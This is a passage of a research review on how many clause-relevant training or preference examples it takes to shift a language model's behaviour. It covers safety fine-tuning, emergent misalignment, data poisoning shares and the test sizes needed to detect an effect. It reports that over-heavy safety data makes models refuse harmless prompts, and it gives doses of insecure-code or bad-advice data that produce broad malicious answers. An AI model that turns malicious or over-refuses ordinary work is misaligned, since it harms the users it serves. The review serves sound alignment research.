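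Before training, the researchers found the opposite pattern. When a judge applied 185 clauses to conversations that people had labelled, positively framed clauses had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice, which would turn 55% agreement into about 61%. The researchers suggest that trained models follow concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals.

The prompts could also explain the difference. People who bait a chatbot probably write more prompts that invite aggression than prompts that call for friendliness, so the negatively framed clauses may have had more matched comparisons. The main results don't include activation rates, so we can't tell whether the framing, the subject or the amount of relevant data caused the difference.

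Results on the medical clause suggest that much of the effect did not come from matched comparisons. The 15-clause model never trained on that clause, yet it scored at least as well on it as the model that did. The 300 prompts are too few to rule out a benefit of several points from training on the clause, but something else must have raised the 15-clause model's score.

The score also seems to reflect more than medicine. If 5% of the test prompts were about medicine, and the trained model won all of those and half of the rest, it would score 52.5%, well short of 62%. Presumably the judge favoured something else about the trained model's answers, such as a more guarded style. A guarded answer contains little aggression, few assumptions and no medical advice, and it is not especially friendly.

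The trained models did better than the original on tests of jailbreaks and misuse. More refusals alone would not explain the results, because the trained models also did better on a test of exaggerated safety, scoring 0.42 and 0.39 compared with 0.56 for the original (lower is better). Training changed the models' behaviour, but we can't tell from the scores for individual clauses which clauses were responsible. That would require each clause's activation rate in training and a separate score for the test prompts to which it applies.

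Low relevance may also have affected the results from before training. Clauses that discourage giving medical and financial advice matched human choices only 51.3% of the time, among the lowest of the 185. If a clause is irrelevant to most conversations and the judge guesses, the match rate should be about this low even when the clause is sensible.

### Experiments that changed the dose

Several groups have varied the number of relevant examples directly. Most used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

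Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, took 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones with safe answers, mostly refusals. The harmful requests came from the red-team conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion, and found similar patterns in all three.

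*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each time, varied the share of bad ones, and monitored an internal feature associated with toxic characters.

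| Relevant examples | Number | Share of training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 100 | 0.5% | Harmfulness begins to fall |
| | 500 to 1,000 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Harmfulness falls substantially |
| | 2,000 | 9.1% | Overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts |
| Bad health advice or insecure code | 300 | 5% | Internal feature rises, but no misalignment detected |
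| Bad health advice | 1,500 | 25% | Misalignment appears |
| Insecure code | 4,500 | 75% | Mild misalignment appears |

The figure of a few hundred examples is easy to misapply to a constitution. The safe answers that Bianchi and colleagues added all trained the models to do roughly the same thing, which was to decline harmful requests. If 1% of the requests concerned a particular subject, 500 examples would include five on it. The researchers did not label the examples by subject, so we don't know whether the models learned anything specific from the few examples on any one subject.

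The form of the examples also mattered. When the test prompts were instructions, training on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" reduced harmful answers less than training on the same requests phrased as instructions. A labeler would mark both versions as relevant to the same clause, so an activation rate would not show this difference.

Wang and colleagues measured how far a bad habit spreads beyond its subject, which is less directly tied to a clause. A model might give bad health advice well before it becomes malicious in general. The rise in the internal feature at 5% shows that training can alter a model before a behavioural test detects anything. Wang and colleagues also caution that 25% is not a lower bound, because earlier work on data poisoning changed behaviour with much smaller shares.

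A small amount of good data also reversed the damage. In a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 35 further training steps with four secure examples each removed nearly all the misalignment. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Later work casts doubt on how general these doses are. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and larger models tended to be more affected. Stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance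 on the intended task. The dose therefore includes the model's size, the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, as well as the number of bad examples.

More recent experiments on safety data mostly found that the right examples matter more than volume. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding safety examples brought diminishing gains and more refusals of harmless requests. A small set worked better if it balanced categories of harm and types of response. *DataRx* (2026) suggests a possible reason small sets can be enough: fine-tuning mainly changes how a model behaves and does not have to teach it the underlying knowledge.

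*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports the figures closest to a published threshold. Its researchers needed at least 60,000 safety examples for the best results without careful selection, but about 13,000 when they chose the mix deliberately. Adding explicitly harmful prompts at first improved safety on both explicit and implicit harms, but after a point, adding more helped only with explicit harms. A dataset can therefore be large and still have too few prompts of a particular kind.

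### From imitation to preferences

The amounts of relevant data that change behaviour in supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to AI feedback. A fine-tuning example shows the model a complete answer to imitate, while a comparison only indicates which of two answers is better. If the preferred answer avoids medical advice but is also shorter and more polite, the preference model could learn to favour any of these features. The clause then affects the final model only through the preference model's scores.

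This suggests that a clause needs more comparisons than fine-tuning examples to change behaviour, but the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. Such a sparse signal can evidently cause broad changes, but the experiment did not vary the share of bad scores, so it does not show what share is needed.

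Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, provide more direct evidence on preferences. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimisation on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of answers. More pairs made the model better at resisting attempts to talk it out of refusing, and pairs filtered for a clearer contrast worked better than the original data. This again supports counting comparisons where the answers differ on the clause. However, they trained the larger settings only once and varied safety data as a whole, not the data for a single norm.

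The same researchers trained models on data about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity alone, and preference training on a single domain often improved general safety too. A clause may therefore seem to work even if very few comparisons match it, because the model has learned enough from comparisons that match related clauses.

### Share or number?

An activation rate is a share, so the number of relevant examples a model trains on also depends on the size of the dataset. One per cent of 10,000 comparisons is 100, and one per cent of a million is 10,000. Should a developer aim for a particular share or a particular number?

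Few of these experiments can separate the effect of the number of relevant examples from the effect of their share, because they changed both at once. Bianchi and colleagues kept the ordinary data fixed and added safety examples, so the number and share rose together. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the same design on a larger scale, with up to about 100,000 safety samples alongside 900,000 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the total fixed and replaced good examples with bad ones, which also changes both the number and the share.

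Training four models would separate them:

| | 10,000 comparisons in total | 100,000 comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 relevant | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 relevant | 10% | 1% |

The two models in each row should behave alike if only the number of relevant comparisons matters, while the two models at 1% should behave alike if only the share matters. The experimenter would have to show every model each comparison equally often, and would probably need to repeat the training several times.

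Until someone runs such a test, the most plausible view is that the answer depends on the rest of the data. Ordinary instructions, such as requests for recipes or summaries, rarely show a model how to respond to a harmful request. Little of the other data therefore contradicted the safe answers that Bianchi and colleagues added, which may be why a share of 2% to 5% was enough. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues used, every good answer on health trained the model in the opposite direction from the bad ones. That could explain why the share mattered more there and why the effect needed at least a quarter of the data. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

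A constitution's clause on accessibility may therefore need only enough varied comparisons, since little else in the data opposes it. But human labels for helpfulness may reward the advice that a clause against medical advice forbids. For that clause, an auditor should also report how many helpfulness comparisons are relevant and how many of those favour the answer the clause forbids.

The order of training complicates both measures. The 140 secure examples that reversed emergent misalignment were about 2% of all the model's fine-tuning examples but 100% of the last phase. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritize checking data near the end of training.

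### What else sets the dose

A blind draw applies a clause to only a fraction of the comparisons it fits, so how the judge chooses clauses can matter as much as the prompts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that avoids blind draws. It sorts requests into categories, such as encouragement of self-harm or a harmless request on a sensitive subject. Each type of request has its own rules for a good response, and a model checks the answer against them during reinforcement learning. A rule about showing empathy to someone in distress is therefore not applied to a request for criminal advice. The method used about 6,700 safety conversations, each with rules for its type.

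Labels can also be wrong. If a judge errs at random in 20% of the matched comparisons, then 80 of every 100 labels push the preference model towards the clause and 20 push it away, for a net push of 60 instead of 100. In a simple model where random variation stays about the same, the developer needs 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons to make the clause's effect equally clear. Error rates can vary greatly between judges. Mu and colleagues found that, on simple statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, their smallest judge was right 44% of the time and their largest 94%.

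More data does not correct errors that are all in the same direction. Of the four clauses on self-identity in the trait experiment, one favours the answer that shows "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favours avoiding any implication that an AI system has a persistent identity. If the judge read both literally, about 5,000 comparisons under the first would have counteracted a similar number under the second, but all of them would count as relevant in an activation rate.

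The effect of relevant data on behaviour also depends on the data's weight in the loss, as with the harmlessness data for the 2023 public constitution, and on overlap between clauses. Such overlap may have contributed to the lower disability bias of the model trained on that constitution.

A model's existing behaviour limits how much training can change it. If the model already complies with a clause in 98% of relevant cases, training can add at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues used their preference model and 12,000 prompts to train two small Llama models that had already had safety training. Both improved on a safety test, but the 1-billion-parameter model gained more than the 3-billion-parameter one, perhaps because it had more left to learn.

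The effect of relevant data may not last if a model is later trained on other data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning two models with about 7 billion parameters. A larger share made the models safer and had an even larger effect on how much of that safety remained after further training on other data, but it also made them somewhat less useful in general. Guan and colleagues found that, across three models, preference training cut the success rate of one jailbreak to 2.7%, but fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised it again to 43.6%. A developer should therefore test whether a model follows a clause both directly after training on it and again when the model is finished.

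### How many test prompts a change requires

Whether a change is measurable depends on the test as well as on the training. Suppose a model follows a clause on 50% of relevant prompts before training and 55% afterwards. To detect the change, a developer tests both models on separate samples of prompts. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately:

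n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%, n is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Compliance before and after | Test prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |
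| 90% and 95% | 430 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% is about 11%. A null result from such a test rules out a very large effect but is weak evidence against a modest one.

Many of the tests described here are about this size. Bianchi and colleagues used sets of 40 to 178 harmful prompts, and Wang and colleagues used 44. These were enough to reveal large changes, but not to identify the amount of relevant data at which a small effect begins. With 300 prompts, the *C3AI* test would reliably detect a difference between two models only if it were at least about 11 points.

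Giving both models the same prompts can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. The number then depends on how often the two models behave differently on the same prompt. If training makes the model start complying on 10% of the prompts and stop complying on 5%, compliance rises by five points. Detecting that rise takes about 470 shared prompts instead of 1,560 for each model. If training changes more of the answers in both directions, the reduction is smaller.

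The test prompts also have to be relevant to the clause. Suppose that only one in ten is relevant and that compliance on those prompts rises by five percentage points. The average over all prompts then rises by half a point, and detecting this would take about 157,000 prompts per model. Writing or selecting relevant prompts for the test takes far less work.

Collecting several answers to each prompt only partly substitutes for using more prompts. To test the traits, Kundu and colleagues collected 17 answers to each of 65 questions, or 1,105 answers from each model. But answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 1,105 answers would provide about as much information as single answers to 123 separate questions.

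A single overall score can also hide the effect of a clause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning them on 13 data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave quite differently. The paper also notes that the rates in earlier studies depended on the small set of questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. A developer should therefore choose the judge and the threshold before training and use them for every dose.

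Even a large test set does not remove the variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and found that their harmfulness scores differed. If compliance varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a true five-point effect with 80% power would take six or seven runs at each dose of relevant data, even with unlimited test prompts.
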